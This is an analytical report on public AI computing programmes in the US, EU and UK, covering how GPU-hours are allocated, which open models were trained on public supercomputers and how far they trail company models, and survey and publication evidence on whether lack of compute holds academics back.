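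The amounts on offer may be much smaller than the rules allow. For regular access, IT4I lists 527,040 node-hours on JUPITER across all projects, about 1% of the machine's annual capacity. It lists a maximum of 220,000 node-hours for one project, or about 880,000 GPU-hours.

Between late 2021 and January 2026, the EU awarded 145 million node-hours to 2,334 projects, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Update* (2026). That is an average of about 62,000 node-hours per project. However, the total covers every access route and includes many hours on ordinary processors, so the average can't be used to estimate what startups have received from the AI Factories.

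The EU also runs competitions with a few large prizes. The first attracted 94 proposals, and four winners shared 8 million GPU-hours on LUMI and Leonardo, according to Androguider's *Unbabel Among First AI Startups to Win Millions of GPU Training Hours* (2024). An equal share of 2 million A100-hours would provide about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly as much as 28 of NAIRR's Nvidia awards. A fifth company, Multiverse Computing, narrowly missed a prize but got 800,000 hours on MareNostrum 5. The winners had to release their models for non-commercial use or publish their findings. EuroHPC JU (2026) announced a second competition in February.

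### The British calls

When the full AIRR opened in July 2025, it offered only small amounts of computing time. DSIT's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* (2025) describes a Gateway route with up to 10,000 GPU-hours for newcomers and people testing their code, and a Rapid Access route with up to 20,000 for small and medium-sized firms developing products. Users had three months to use either award. In a later call, UKRI, the public body that distributes research funding, offered 50,000–150,000 hours per project from a total of 2 million.

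The 2026 *AI open access call* was larger, with about 8 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, roughly a sixth of what the machine can supply in a year. Applicants could request between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours, the maximum being equivalent to 160 chips for a year.

UKRI asked applicants to review up to five of each other's proposals and rejected any applicant who didn't. It then sorted the proposals into three tiers. The top tier had priority, and proposals in the middle tier entered a partial lottery until the hours ran out. A lottery is a reasonable way to choose when reviewers can't reliably tell which of several good proposals is best, and it may reduce the advantage of well-known applicants.

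Companies in this call, unlike universities, also had to put in their own money, because British subsidy law limits how much of a project the state can pay for. Compute from AIRR could make up at most 70% of a small firm's project costs for industrial research, and 45% for experimental development, which is closer to a finished product. If a small firm wanted 500,000 GPU-hours worth $2 each, the compute would be worth $1 million, and the firm would need to spend at least about $430,000 of its own money on a research project or $1.2 million on a development project. A startup with very little money could therefore qualify for free compute but be unable to accept it.

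The government has a separate route for startups it considers strategically important. Its Sovereign AI fund invests in companies and can give each one up to 1 million GPU-hours, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. Sovereign AI says this access is for a small number of companies. It received more than 200 applications in the first three months, for a total of over 67 million GPU-hours, according to its *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Supplying that many hours would take all of Isambard-AI's capacity for almost 17 months. The fund responded by doubling the compute available to its startups, but its announcement did not include a total in hours.

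The open call's terms also let UKRI and the responsible ministry pause a user's access to make room for high-priority work or urgent national needs, with as much notice as possible. A pause would be a nuisance for most research, but it could be more serious for a company with a launch date or a team using 160 chips for one model.

### Which academics benefit

The best data on who uses public machines comes from the NSF's general supercomputing programmes, XSEDE and its successor ACCESS. White, DeLeon and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of ACCESS allocated cyberinfrastructure usage*, analysed usage logs from 2014 to 2023. R1 universities, those with the highest research activity, accounted for 70.8% of the users and 77.3% of the computing used.

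These figures imply that the average user at an R1 university consumed about 1.4 times as much as the average user elsewhere. Most of the imbalance therefore came from the number of users, and much less from the amount each one got. The imbalance isn't necessarily unfair, since R1 universities probably employ most of the people who do this kind of research.

Computing time was even more concentrated among individuals. In the first 16 months of ACCESS, from September 2022, the top 10% of lead researchers accounted for just under 80% of the computing. Over the decade, the number of users grew, mainly because research groups had more students, while the number of lead researchers stayed flat. The programmes therefore reached more people, but mostly through the kinds of groups they already served.

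Over the same 16 months, ACCESS served about 35,000 people through science gateways, websites that let people run particular programs on a supercomputer without knowing how to operate one. That is three times as many as submitted jobs directly, and the gateways used only 3% of the computing. The 35,000 includes some double-counting, because a few people used several gateways. Even so, a programme could evidently help a great many people while taking little computing time from large projects.

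Most of the work in these logs was not AI, and graphics chips still accounted for a small but fast-growing share of the total. NAIRR's users may be more varied. The pilot has supported teams in every state, and Microsoft, one of its partners, encourages requests from rural areas, minority-serving institutions and states that receive little research money. But support for teams in every state is weak evidence of variety, because almost every state has at least one large research university.

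NAIRR's short request form should help people at smaller institutions, who often have heavy teaching loads and little administrative support. Allen and Taufer argue that the time it takes to compete for resources is itself a barrier for them. Applicants must still include a detailed estimate of their computing needs, preferably based on tests, and a common reason for rejection is that a team has no experience at the scale it proposes. Researchers who already have good machines will find both requirements easier to meet. The starter awards are meant to reduce this advantage by letting a team run its tests on a NAIRR machine first.

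### Demand that the records miss

An application count leaves out everyone who could not apply or didn't think it worthwhile. American startups without federal grants are the clearest case. When NSF asked people how they would use NAIRR, 164 of about 1,330 answers (12%) were research and development for a product, according to Antypas. Those answers came only from people who had heard of NAIRR and chose to respond.

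The limits on each route also affect what people request. A team that needs 5 million GPU-hours will either not apply to a call with a limit of 1.4 million or will describe a smaller project. But free computing encourages people to ask for more than they need, so the 67 million hours that British startups requested probably overstates what they would have bought at market prices. Applications are good evidence that demand exceeds supply, but not of the size of the gap.

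Award records are also a poor guide to results. They count projects, states and hours, so a project that never used its allocation looks the same as one that led to a discovery. NAIRR and the EU both require users to submit final reports, which would be a much better basis for judging the programmes than the totals they publicise.

### Many small awards or a few large ones

UKRI could have divided the 8 million hours in its 2026 call among 160 projects at the minimum size, or among five at the maximum with a million hours left over. The better choice depends on the work. A hundred teams looking for flaws in existing models will probably find more with 80,000 hours each than one team would with all 8 million. But if a model takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train, 28 teams with 50,000 hours each can't train it on their own, even though their combined hours would be enough.

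NAIRR has mostly spread its computing time across many projects, which suits its aims of training people and supporting many kinds of research. Antypas concluded from the first year that "consortia may be needed for the largest scales", in which groups of researchers would combine their requests. This would allow larger models without NSF having to favour one university, but the members would have to agree on what to build.

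The EU pursues the two aims through separate schemes. Playground and Fast Lane give small amounts of computing time to almost any startup whose project is technically feasible, while the competitions give millions of hours to a few. Britain now has a similar mix, though the managers of its Sovereign AI fund choose companies partly for their strategic value, as an investor might.

Large awards favour applicants who already have resources. The British open call scores teams on their previous use of AI chips, which helps those who could already afford them. The criterion is still sensible, because an inexperienced team could waste a million hours. Unbabel, one of the winners of the first EU competition, was nearly ten years old and had raised close to $100 million. At $1.50–3.00 per GPU-hour, 2 million hours would be worth $3–6 million, which Unbabel could perhaps have paid itself. An award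 of 50,000 hours may make more difference to a startup with two founders than 2 million hours would to a company like Unbabel.

No programme has yet had to choose between supporting many companies and supporting one training run of 10^26 FLOP. British startups requested 67 million GPU-hours in three months, which is almost exactly enough for one run of that size. A government with that much time to allocate could support over 200 companies at an average of 335,000 hours each, or one attempt at training a single model.

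## Models that universities and startups have trained on public machines

Swiss researchers used about 6 million GPU-hours on a public supercomputer to train Apertus, a language model released in September 2025. A startup can request at most 2.4 million GPU-hours through the EU's standard routes, so Apertus is a good test of what public compute can produce when one project gets an unusually large amount of it. Training Apertus took about a third as much computation as training GPT-4. In English, it was roughly as good as a much smaller model Meta had released 14 months earlier. But it covers far more languages, and its makers published their data and methods.

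Other universities and several startups have trained smaller models on public machines. None of the models described here was close to the frontier when it came out.

### Estimating the compute behind a model

Few developers publish the total FLOP of a training run, but the usual rule (six times the parameters used per token, times the training tokens) gives a good estimate. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Predicting the next token takes two, because the model multiplies each parameter by another number and adds the result to a running total. The training program then compares the prediction with the real text and works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more.

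Apertus has 70 billion parameters and its makers trained it on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) gives an estimate of 6.74 × 10^24, which is 7% higher than the rule's. Most of the difference probably comes from work that the rule leaves out, mainly the comparisons between tokens that let a model use context.

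Parameter count alone is a poor guide to training compute. BLOOM, the main precedent for Apertus, has 176 billion parameters. The BigScience research collaboration trained it in 2022 on France's Jean Zay supercomputer with about 366 billion tokens, which took about 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Prelude 9B, a European model released in December 2026, has about a twentieth as many parameters, but training it took about 40% more compute because its developers used 27 times as much text.

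The German model Soofi S has 31.6 billion parameters but uses only about 3.2 billion for each token. Training it on 27 trillion tokens therefore took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of what it would have taken if every token used all the parameters.

BLOOM was about the same size as GPT-3, which OpenAI had released two years earlier, and took slightly more compute to train. Apertus came out two and a half years after GPT-4 and took a third as much compute to train. By this measure, the largest public projects have fallen further behind.

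### Apertus

Alps, the Swiss national supercomputer, has 10,752 GH200 chips, about as many as Horizon and twice as many as Isambard-AI. It is the same kind of shared scientific machine as those in the three programmes, though it belongs to none of them. Two universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, worked with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and used between 2,048 and 4,096 chips at a time. They used 6 million GPU-hours in total, about 6% of what Alps can supply in a year, which would cost about $12 million at $2 an hour.

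That figure leaves out failures, downtime and a slow start. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that repeating the run would realistically take 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million GPU-hours. The chips would average about 21% of their peak speed. The estimate that JUPITER could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 120 days was based on 40% of peak speed. At the Apertus rate, the same run would take about 230 days.

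*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) explains where some of the time went. Alps had run large scientific jobs before, but never a complete training run of this size. Slow storage and a driver fault made the speed of early runs vary widely. The engineers expected something to fail every few hours, so they saved the model's state every 250 steps. Because the machine limited how long a job could run, they had each job put the next one in the queue.

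The project affected other users too. Preparing the training text slowed the shared storage system. Checking whether websites allowed AI crawling produced so much traffic that internet providers mistook it for an attack. If they had blocked CSCS, other scientists would have lost access to outside services. CSCS also temporarily gave the project extra nodes to meet its release deadline.

GPU-hours alone would not have solved these problems. CSCS engineers rewrote part of the team's code to make it about 20% faster, and staff from Nvidia and HPE, which supplied the chips and the machine, are among Coles's co-authors. The Apertus report credits about 100 people. A second run on Alps should be easier because CSCS has made some of the improvements permanent, but a university that won the same number of hours elsewhere might have to repeat much of this work.

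### EuroLLM and OpenEuroLLM

The EuroLLM project is a consortium of universities and companies that trains models for all 24 official EU languages and 11 others. *EuroLLM-9B* (2025) calls the project's December 2024 model the most capable open European model of its size at the time. Its larger successor, EuroLLM-22B, has 22.6 billion parameters. The team trained it on 4 trillion tokens using 400 H100s on MareNostrum 5, under one of the EU's extreme-scale grants, according to utter-project's *Model Card for EuroLLM-22B*.

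The rule gives 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP for EuroLLM-22B, a twelfth of the compute for Apertus. At 30–40% utilisation, the run would have taken 380,000–500,000 GPU-hours, or six to seven weeks on less than a tenth of MareNostrum 5. The project has since won 2 million GPU-hours on JUPITER for models that handle more than text, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Europe takes another step toward AI sovereignty with the launch of EuroLLM-22B*. At 40% utilisation, the new allocation would provide about five times the compute used for EuroLLM-22B.

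OpenEuroLLM, a separate EU-funded consortium of 20 organisations, received far more. In December 2025 it announced a grant of over 10 million GPU-hours on LUMI, Leonardo, JUPITER and MareNostrum 5 (OpenEuroLLM, 2025). If all of these were H100-hours, they would be enough for about two training runs the size of Apertus, but many will be on older chips. Three months later, project leader Jan Hajič said in OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026) that finding enough compute for the final models was still a significant challenge.

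The OpenEuroLLM consortium released its first official model, Prelude 9B, on 3 December 2026. OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B* reports that the consortium trained the model on about 10 trillion tokens with 1,024 of Leonardo's chips, and that the design closely follows Qwen 3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. At 40% utilisation, training would have taken about 1.2 million A100-hours, or seven weeks. The model covers 36 languages, but about 80% of the text is English, and OpenEuroLLM calls it experimental. KIberblick's *Prelude 9B* (2026) warns that anyone expecting a European chat assistant will be disappointed, because the conversational version is still to come.

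OpenEuroLLM may be using most of its computing time to prepare for larger models. It has trained a range of 2-billion-parameter models to find out how much of each language to include. Frontier developers do the same kind of work on a much larger scale, and a project that used its whole allocation on one training run would have to guess the right mix.

### The Allen Institute moved to its own clusters

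*OLMo* (2024) describes how the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, trained its first 7-billion-parameter model twice, once on LUMI, a European public machine, and once on a cluster belonging to the company MosaicML. The institute wanted to check that its code worked equally well on AMD and Nvidia chips, and the two runs gave nearly identical results.

By the next generation of models, the institute had two clusters of its own. One has 1,024 H100s and can run dozens of training jobs at once, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that a 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days on a cluster of that size, from the start of training to evaluation. That is 1.4 million GPU-hours, less than a quarter of the hours used for Apertus, and would cost $2.75 million at $2 an hour.

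In August 2025 NSF and Nvidia agreed to contribute $75 million and $77 million respectively to the institute's next open models. NSF's share is more than twice what it awarded to the NAIRR operations centre a year later. The institute is also moving to designs that use only part of the model for each token, as Soofi S does. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes new software for training such models and reports tests on 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips.

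OLMo therefore shows what public money can do when a team also controls its hardware. An allocation on a public machine ends after a fixed period, while the institute can keep experimenting between releases and does not have to share its cluster with climate researchers. Few universities could raise that much money.

### The models side by side

The table includes Soofi S and TildeOpen, a model from the Latvian language-technology company Tilde. Estimated GPU-hours assume 40% utilisation. The FLOP figures come from the rule, except those for Apertus and Olmo 3. The FLOP figure for Olmo 3 is the most computation its cluster could have done in 56 days at 40% utilisation.

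| Model | Machine and chips | GPU-hours | Parameters used per token | Tokens | FLOP | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | Jean Zay, 384 A100 | 1.1 million | 176 billion | 0.37 trillion | 3.9 × 10^23 | July 2022 |
| OLMo 7B | LUMI, up to 1,024 MI250X | – | 7 billion | 2.5 trillion | 1.0 × 10^23 | February 2024 |
| Apertus 70B | Alps, up to 4,096 GH200 | 6 million | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.7 × 10^24 | September 2025 |
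| EuroLLM-22B | MareNostrum 5, 400 H100 | about 0.4 million (estimate) | 22.6 billion | 4 trillion | 5.4 × 10^23 | around December 2025 |
| TildeOpen | LUMI, 768 MI250X | 1.5 million | 30 billion | 2 trillion | 3.6 × 10^23 | by March 2026 |
| Prelude 9B | Leonardo, 1,024 A100 | about 1.2 million (estimate) | 9.1 billion | 10 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 | December 2026 |
| *Private clusters* | | | | | | |
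| Olmo 3 32B | Allen Institute, 1,024 H100 | 1.4 million | 32 billion | – | at most 2 × 10^24 | late 2025 |
| Soofi S | Deutsche Telekom, up to 512 B200 | 0.25 million | 3.2 billion | 27 trillion | 5 × 10^23 | report in July 2026 |

Every model trained on a public machine except Apertus took less than 10^24 FLOP. JUPITER could perform that much computation in little more than a day at 40% utilisation. The machines could support much larger models, but so far their operators have mostly given language-model projects a small part of the hardware for a few weeks or months.

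### How far behind the models were

*EuroLLM-22B* (Ramos, Alves and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful comparison. The researchers tested their own model against open models from companies and research groups, but not against any closed models. They had an interest in the result, but they published the testing code.

The table gives scores out of 100. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, GPQA has difficult science questions, and MATH-500 has mathematics problems. HumanEval tests the ability to write short computer programs. WMT25 measures translation, here between English and other official EU languages.

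| Model | Developer | MMLU | GPQA | MATH-500 | HumanEval | WMT25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-22B | consortium, public machine | 69.8 | 26.8 | 54.5 | 53.9 | 80.9 |
| Apertus 70B | universities, public machine | 67.9 | 21.4 | 42.3 | 44.5 | 82.0 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Allen Institute | 80.1 | 36.0 | 85.7 | 87.6 | 57.2 |
| Mistral 3.2 24B | Mistral AI | 77.3 | 47.5 | 81.5 | 73.6 | 70.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta | 68.3 | 26.8 | 49.4 | 59.3 | 68.9 |
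| Gemma 3 27B | Google | 80.4 | 47.6 | 88.5 | 73.2 | 83.9 |
| Qwen 3 30B-A3B | Alibaba | 85.0 | 58.6 | 89.7 | 75.0 | 77.9 |

In English, Apertus did worse than Llama 3.1 8B on eight of the ten tests, although it has nearly nine times as many parameters. Meta released Llama 3.1 8B in July 2024, so Apertus was at least 14 months behind companies' open models. On GPQA, where random guessing scores 25, neither Apertus nor EuroLLM-22B did appreciably better. Olmo 3.1 was roughly level with Gemma 3, which came out about nine months earlier.

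The gap with closed models was larger. OpenAI reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 scored 86.4 on MMLU and the older GPT-3.5 scored 70.0. Different testing methods can move such scores by several points, but 30 months later Apertus was still well below GPT-4 and closer to GPT-3.5. In English, the public models were probably more than two and a half years behind the best closed ones.

In translation, models trained on public machines were hardly behind companies' open models. EuroLLM-22B came within a few points of Gemma 3 on WMT25 and was level with it on two other translation tests. It also translated much better than Mistral's model of similar size, though Mistral's was far ahead on science and mathematics. A public project can apparently match companies' open models at a task it prioritises. It is unclear how it would compare with closed models, which may translate better still.

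#### Why compute explains only part of the gap

After both models were trained to follow instructions, EuroLLM-22B beat Apertus on eight of the ten English tests with a twelfth of the training compute. Apertus was ahead before that stage, which suggests that much of its disadvantage came from the later training.

Ramos and colleagues have more direct evidence for this. They repeated EuroLLM-22B's instruction training with better data and kept the underlying model much the same. Its HumanEval score rose from 43.1 to 53.9, and its MMLU score from 65.3 to 69.8. Instruction training needs good examples and skilled people, but far less compute than training the underlying model.

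But many of the training examples came from companies' models. The EuroLLM team collected answers to a large set of questions from open models, including Qwen, Llama and models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and used another model to pick the best ones. This was a sensible way to save money, but it means the quality of a public model depends partly on what private developers choose to release. If companies stopped publishing strong open models, public projects would lose a cheap source of training data, though they would also face less competition.

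Germany's Soofi S is another case where better methods made up for less compute. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) reports that it outscores Apertus 70B and Olmo 3 32B in the two languages. It was trained with about a thirteenth of Apertus's compute. It had the advantages of coming ten months after Apertus, using a design that Nvidia had published, and concentrating on two languages, while Apertus covers over 1,800.

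Germany's economics ministry paid for the Soofi S model, but the consortium trained it on Deutsche Telekom's commercial cloud in Munich. The run took seven weeks and used 253,000 chip-hours on Blackwell chips. A government that wants one model of this size can evidently rent the hardware, but students and smaller research groups would then get no use of it.

### What the public models provide that private ones do not

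Companies such as Meta and Alibaba let anyone download some of their models, but they usually say little about the training data, so a researcher who finds that such a model can reproduce a news article can't check how often the article appeared in training. Researchers can check this for Apertus, whose makers released the scripts that rebuild the dataset, along with the code and intermediate versions of the model. The makers also planted artificial text in the data so that others could study how models memorise training text and how an attacker might corrupt their training.

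Hernández-Cano and colleagues also set themselves stricter legal limits than most developers. They excluded websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, even from web crawls made before the opt-out. They also left some tokens out of the learning signal, which kept the model from learning long passages word for word, even those it had seen 128 times. The restrictions on data may have reduced Apertus's performance, in which case its benchmark scores understate what the same compute could have produced.

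Prelude 9B is similarly open. OpenEuroLLM has published its training logs and most of the data, and KIberblick reports that data from the last phase will follow. The consortium also helped build MixtureVitae, a dataset that uses only permissively licensed text. The consortium says it can match or beat well-known datasets that are less strict about their sources. Such a dataset could be more valuable than the model, because other teams can use it for years.

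Public models also serve languages that bring companies little revenue. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026), in *TildeOpen LLM*, estimate that existing models serve the first languages of nearly 170 million Europeans only partly or poorly. They had just 9.8 billion tokens of Latvian, compared with almost 400 billion of English. To compensate, they repeated text in the smaller languages up to 2.5 times. They also sampled all the languages equally for the first 7.5% and the last 25% of training, and used most of the text in the larger languages in between.

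In human evaluations, TildeOpen made up to ten times fewer errors per 100 words than Google's Gemma 2 in some smaller languages. But on a translated version of MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it scored 59.9%, nearly ten points below the best of the three models that Bergmanis and colleagues compared it with. It could still suit a business that needs correct Latvian more than broad knowledge.

These benefits matter most for independent research, where a fully documented model can be useful even if it is two years out of date. They don't help much with checking the leading developers' claims. Studying Apertus, for example, may teach researchers how memorisation works in general, but not what a closed model has memorised.

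### Startups

Mistral AI, Europe's best-known AI developer, is weak evidence for the success of public compute, though it is often cited as an example. In *Mistral 7B* (2023), the announcement of its first model, the company thanked Leonardo's operators for "their resources and help" and CoreWeave, a private cloud company, for help with "our cluster". A few months later, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told TechCrunch for *EU to expand support for AI startups to tap its supercomputers* that Mistral had run a few small experiments on Leonardo while the machine was starting up, but had trained all its models on its own cluster.

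Mistral has since gone further in the same direction, announcing in *Mistral Compute* (2025) that it would build AI infrastructure for itself and others. Red Hot Cyber's *Mistral AI Unveils Powerful Open Source Models for Advanced AI Applications* (2025) reports that the company trained Mistral Large 3 on about 3,000 H200s. That is fewer chips than Apertus used at its peak, and an H200 is no faster at arithmetic than a GH200. Mistral's advantages over the Swiss universities probably lie more in its data, full-time staff and ability to run experiments all year than in the size of one cluster.

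Several smaller firms did train their models on public machines:

- Tilde used 1.5 million GPU-hours on LUMI for TildeOpen, with backing from the European Commission.
- Domyn, an Italian company, trained a 10-billion-parameter reasoning model on Leonardo and released it in May 2026. Domyn (2026) says that it competes directly with leading American and Chinese models of its kind.
- Dragon LLM, formerly Lingua Custodia, won support in the EU's first AI competition and has used both Leonardo and JUPITER. The European Commission's *Commission supports breakthrough European AI architecture developed on EuroHPC supercomputers* credits its design with matching leading models on a third of the computing power.
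- Pleias, a French company, used Jean Zay to train models only on text that anyone may redistribute, as GENCI's *Pleias 1.0* explains.

The performance claims for Domyn and Dragon LLM come from the company and its sponsor, so they need independent tests. All four firms work in areas where the largest general-purpose model may not be the best product, such as small languages, customers who must run a model on their own computers, or text with clear legal status. Public compute seems to help startups build models for such markets. But releasing a model does not show that a firm has found customers, and some of these firms might have raised the money to train one without public compute.

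Domyn calls Leonardo's operator a long-time partner, and Dragon LLM has moved from one public machine to a newer one. The Finnish company Silo AI trained an early model on LUMI and said this had been extremely expensive because the machine lacks Nvidia chips, according to Sifted's *EU will allow European AI startups to use supercomputers*. Silo AI helps to lead OpenEuroLLM and now belongs to AMD, which makes LUMI's chips. No startup has reached the frontier using a public machine. Mistral, the startup that came closest to the frontier, relied on private hardware from its first model onwards.

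A startup or public body can also adapt an existing model, which takes much less compute than training a new one. The European Commission's translation department released its own model in July 2026, built on Mistral's open Mixtral, according to Slator (2026). EuroHPC JU's *Leveraging high quality internal data of the European Institutions at scale* lists an award of 50,000 node-hours on Leonardo for the project, or about 200,000 A100-hours. Measured in FLOP, that is roughly a hundredth of the compute for Apertus. The Commission got a model suited to the EU's terminology but still depended on a private company for the base model.

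### Isambard-AI and the projects that attract less attention

Isambard-AI has not yet produced a well-known general-purpose model on the scale of Apertus, although its hardware could train one. Repeating the Apertus run would take three quarters of Isambard-AI's chips for about three months. The size of awards is more likely the obstacle, since the run's 6 million GPU-hours are more than four times the limit in Britain's 2026 open call.

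Isambard-AI's published uses are smaller and more varied. Researchers used it for *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), a project that trained a model on historical text. *Retrieval-augmented reasoning with lean language models* (2025) reports about 700 GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, alongside work on a commercial cloud and another university machine. The researchers adapted a 32-billion-parameter model in a final run of about 80 GPU-hours. They also found that a machine with four chips per node was less efficient for this work than cloud servers with more chips per node, because they had to spread the job over six nodes.

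The strongest British evidence comes from safety research. Geodesic Research, a charity-funded group, says in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) that its work was possible only because AISI had given it access to Isambard-AI. Few authors go that far in their acknowledgements, although acknowledgements tend to be generous. The group also used free credits from OpenAI and Anthropic to generate data and judge results, so it still depended partly on those companies.

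Large awards do not always lead to prominent models. EuroHPC JU's *EuroLingua GPT* records a grant of 2.2 million node-hours on MareNostrum 5, from May 2024 to April 2025, for a model covering all European languages. With four GPUs per node, that is 8.8 million GPU-hours, about as many as Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that repeating the whole Apertus run would take. Ramos and colleagues and Bergmanis and colleagues both looked for European competitors, but neither team included a EuroLingua GPT model in its comparisons. The project may have used fewer hours than it was granted, or used them for research on data and training methods, which was among its aims.

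Successful teams publish long reports, which their funders publicise, while a team with a mediocre model has little reason to publish or publicise its results. Apertus, EuroLLM and TildeOpen are therefore probably better than what a typical award of the same size produces.

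## Surveys and publication data: does lack of compute hold academics back?

Academics write about three quarters of the papers on foundation models (large models that people adapt to many tasks), but they produce only about 1% of notable AI models. Lack of compute clearly keeps most academics from training large models. Its effect on the rest of their research is harder to judge, because they tend to choose questions that suit the hardware they have.

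The share of papers comes from *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which covers 6,517 papers from eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024, including several hundred that were rejected or withdrawn. The senior author was an academic on 4,851 of the papers and a company employee on 1,425.

The share of models comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which counts 95 notable models from 2025. Companies alone produced 87, companies and academics together produced five, and academics alone produced one. Epoch AI chooses these models by hand, for reasons such as high citation counts or state-of-the-art performance, so the list probably misses many smaller academic models.

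### How academia lost ground

Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues found in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) that academic laboratories built about 65% of the notable models that used the most compute for their time in the early 2010s, but only about 10% by the early 2020s. The largest academic-led language model they identified was ProtT5-XXL, a protein model built with public supercomputers at Oak Ridge. It used less than 1% of the compute of the largest industry model.

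Academics also became less prominent in the research topics that relied most on compute. Besiroglu and colleagues counted terms such as "GPU" and "large-scale" in the abstracts of about 1.2 million papers from 2012 to 2021. When these terms became 10% more common in a topic, the share of papers by academic-only teams fell by 1.73%, and by 2.76% in language modelling. But this is only a correlation. Companies may have entered these topics because they saw commercial uses, and brought their hardware with them.

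Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, came closer to finding a cause. Deep learning quickly became popular after a team won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest with a model trained on graphics chips. Ahmed and Wahed used 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences to estimate what would have happened without this unexpected change. For comparison, they used conferences outside AI, which deep learning had affected much less.

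By one estimate, large technology firms published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference than they otherwise would have, and the top 50 universities published 40 more. Universities ranked 201–300 published 14 fewer by the same estimate, and those ranked 301–500 published five fewer.

This is good evidence that deep learning concentrated AI research, but weaker evidence that compute was the reason. The deep learning boom also raised salaries and made large private datasets more valuable. Ahmed and Wahed cite a count showing that large firms hired 180 professors from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. Their argument that compute was the reason is based on text analysis, which found that large firms published more on deep learning than universities did.

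Academics adapted partly by studying models that companies had released. Google published its language model BERT in 2018, and by 2021 about 3% of all papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, studied or used BERT or closely related models. In Hao and colleagues' more recent sample, Meta's Llama models were the most widely used. Using released models saves universities a great deal of money, but it lets companies influence what academics study by choosing which models to release.

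### Hardware and citations

Most published AI research uses little hardware. The median accepted paper in Hao and colleagues' data used four GPUs, while the mean was 46 because a few projects used far more. Only papers on pretraining used significantly more GPUs than others, and these made up 13% of the sample. The rest mostly adapted existing models or studied how they behave in use.

Papers that use more hardware tend to be cited slightly more. In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) examined 13,921 papers from three leading language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. They measured each paper's hardware by multiplying the number of GPUs by their peak speed. In 2020–2023, the top 20% of papers by this measure used 84–90% of the hardware but received only 27–32% of the citations.

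After adjusting for year, venue and topic, Chen and colleagues found that having ten times as much hardware was associated with a rise of 3.5 percentile points in citations, for example from the 50th percentile to the 53.5th. That would be a small effect even if the extra hardware caused all of it, and some of the difference may reflect better-known teams having more GPUs.

The correlation is stronger across science as a whole. Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov (2025) analysed over five million papers and found that those combining AI with supercomputing were up to three times more likely to introduce new concepts. But ambitious teams are more likely to seek out a supercomputer, so giving one to an average team wouldn't necessarily have the same effect.

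Papers are also an unreliable record of the hardware used. Only 38.5% of those in Chen and colleagues' sample gave both the type and number of GPUs. Hao and colleagues asked authors how many GPUs they had used and could compare 140 answers with the published papers. In 46% of cases, the authors had used more GPUs than the paper stated, often for experiments they left out.

A bigger problem is that publication data include only work researchers managed to do. If a professor drops an idea because it needs 500 GPUs and writes a good paper using four instead, the data show a successful project that needed little compute.

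### Two surveys that seem to disagree

Surveys can ask about the abandoned ideas, but the two main surveys of researchers give different impressions. Both are now a few years old.

In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Two thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's cluster at three out of five or lower, and 41% could not run a job across more than one server. Some waited two or three days for a GPU, and longer before conference deadlines.

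The survey's best-known figure is that 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. They could still have had compute, since universities had a good reason to buy hardware instead of renting it. Khandelwal and colleagues point out that a university could buy a server with eight A100s for less than $200,000, while reserving a similar one from Amazon for five years would cost about $650,000.

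The CSET survey found that compute was not the main constraint for most researchers. According to CSET's *Compute Survey 2022*, the think tank ran the survey in June and July 2022 and published the results in a 2023 report and a later conference paper, *Resource Democratization* by Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024). The paper draws on 410 complete and 123 partial responses from AI researchers in the United States, about two thirds of them academics.

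In a survey by Gelles and colleagues, 90% of respondents rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project, while 52% said the same of large amounts of compute. If their budget doubled, 52% said they would first hire people and about a fifth said they would first buy compute. Respondents also rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of data or researchers than for lack of compute.

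These results are compatible with the later survey, mainly because the questions were different. Khandelwal and colleagues asked what hardware respondents had and whether they were satisfied with it, while Gelles and colleagues asked respondents to weigh compute against their other needs. A professor could be unhappy with four GPUs and still want another programmer more. Over the previous two years, 76% of the CSET respondents had at least sometimes revised projects because they didn't have enough compute.

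The field also changed between the surveys. At the eight conferences Hao and colleagues studied, the share of accepted papers about foundation models rose from 2% in 2022 to 35% in 2024. CSET's respondents answered months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and many worked in areas such as robotics and computer vision. Researchers asked the same questions today might well express more concern about compute.

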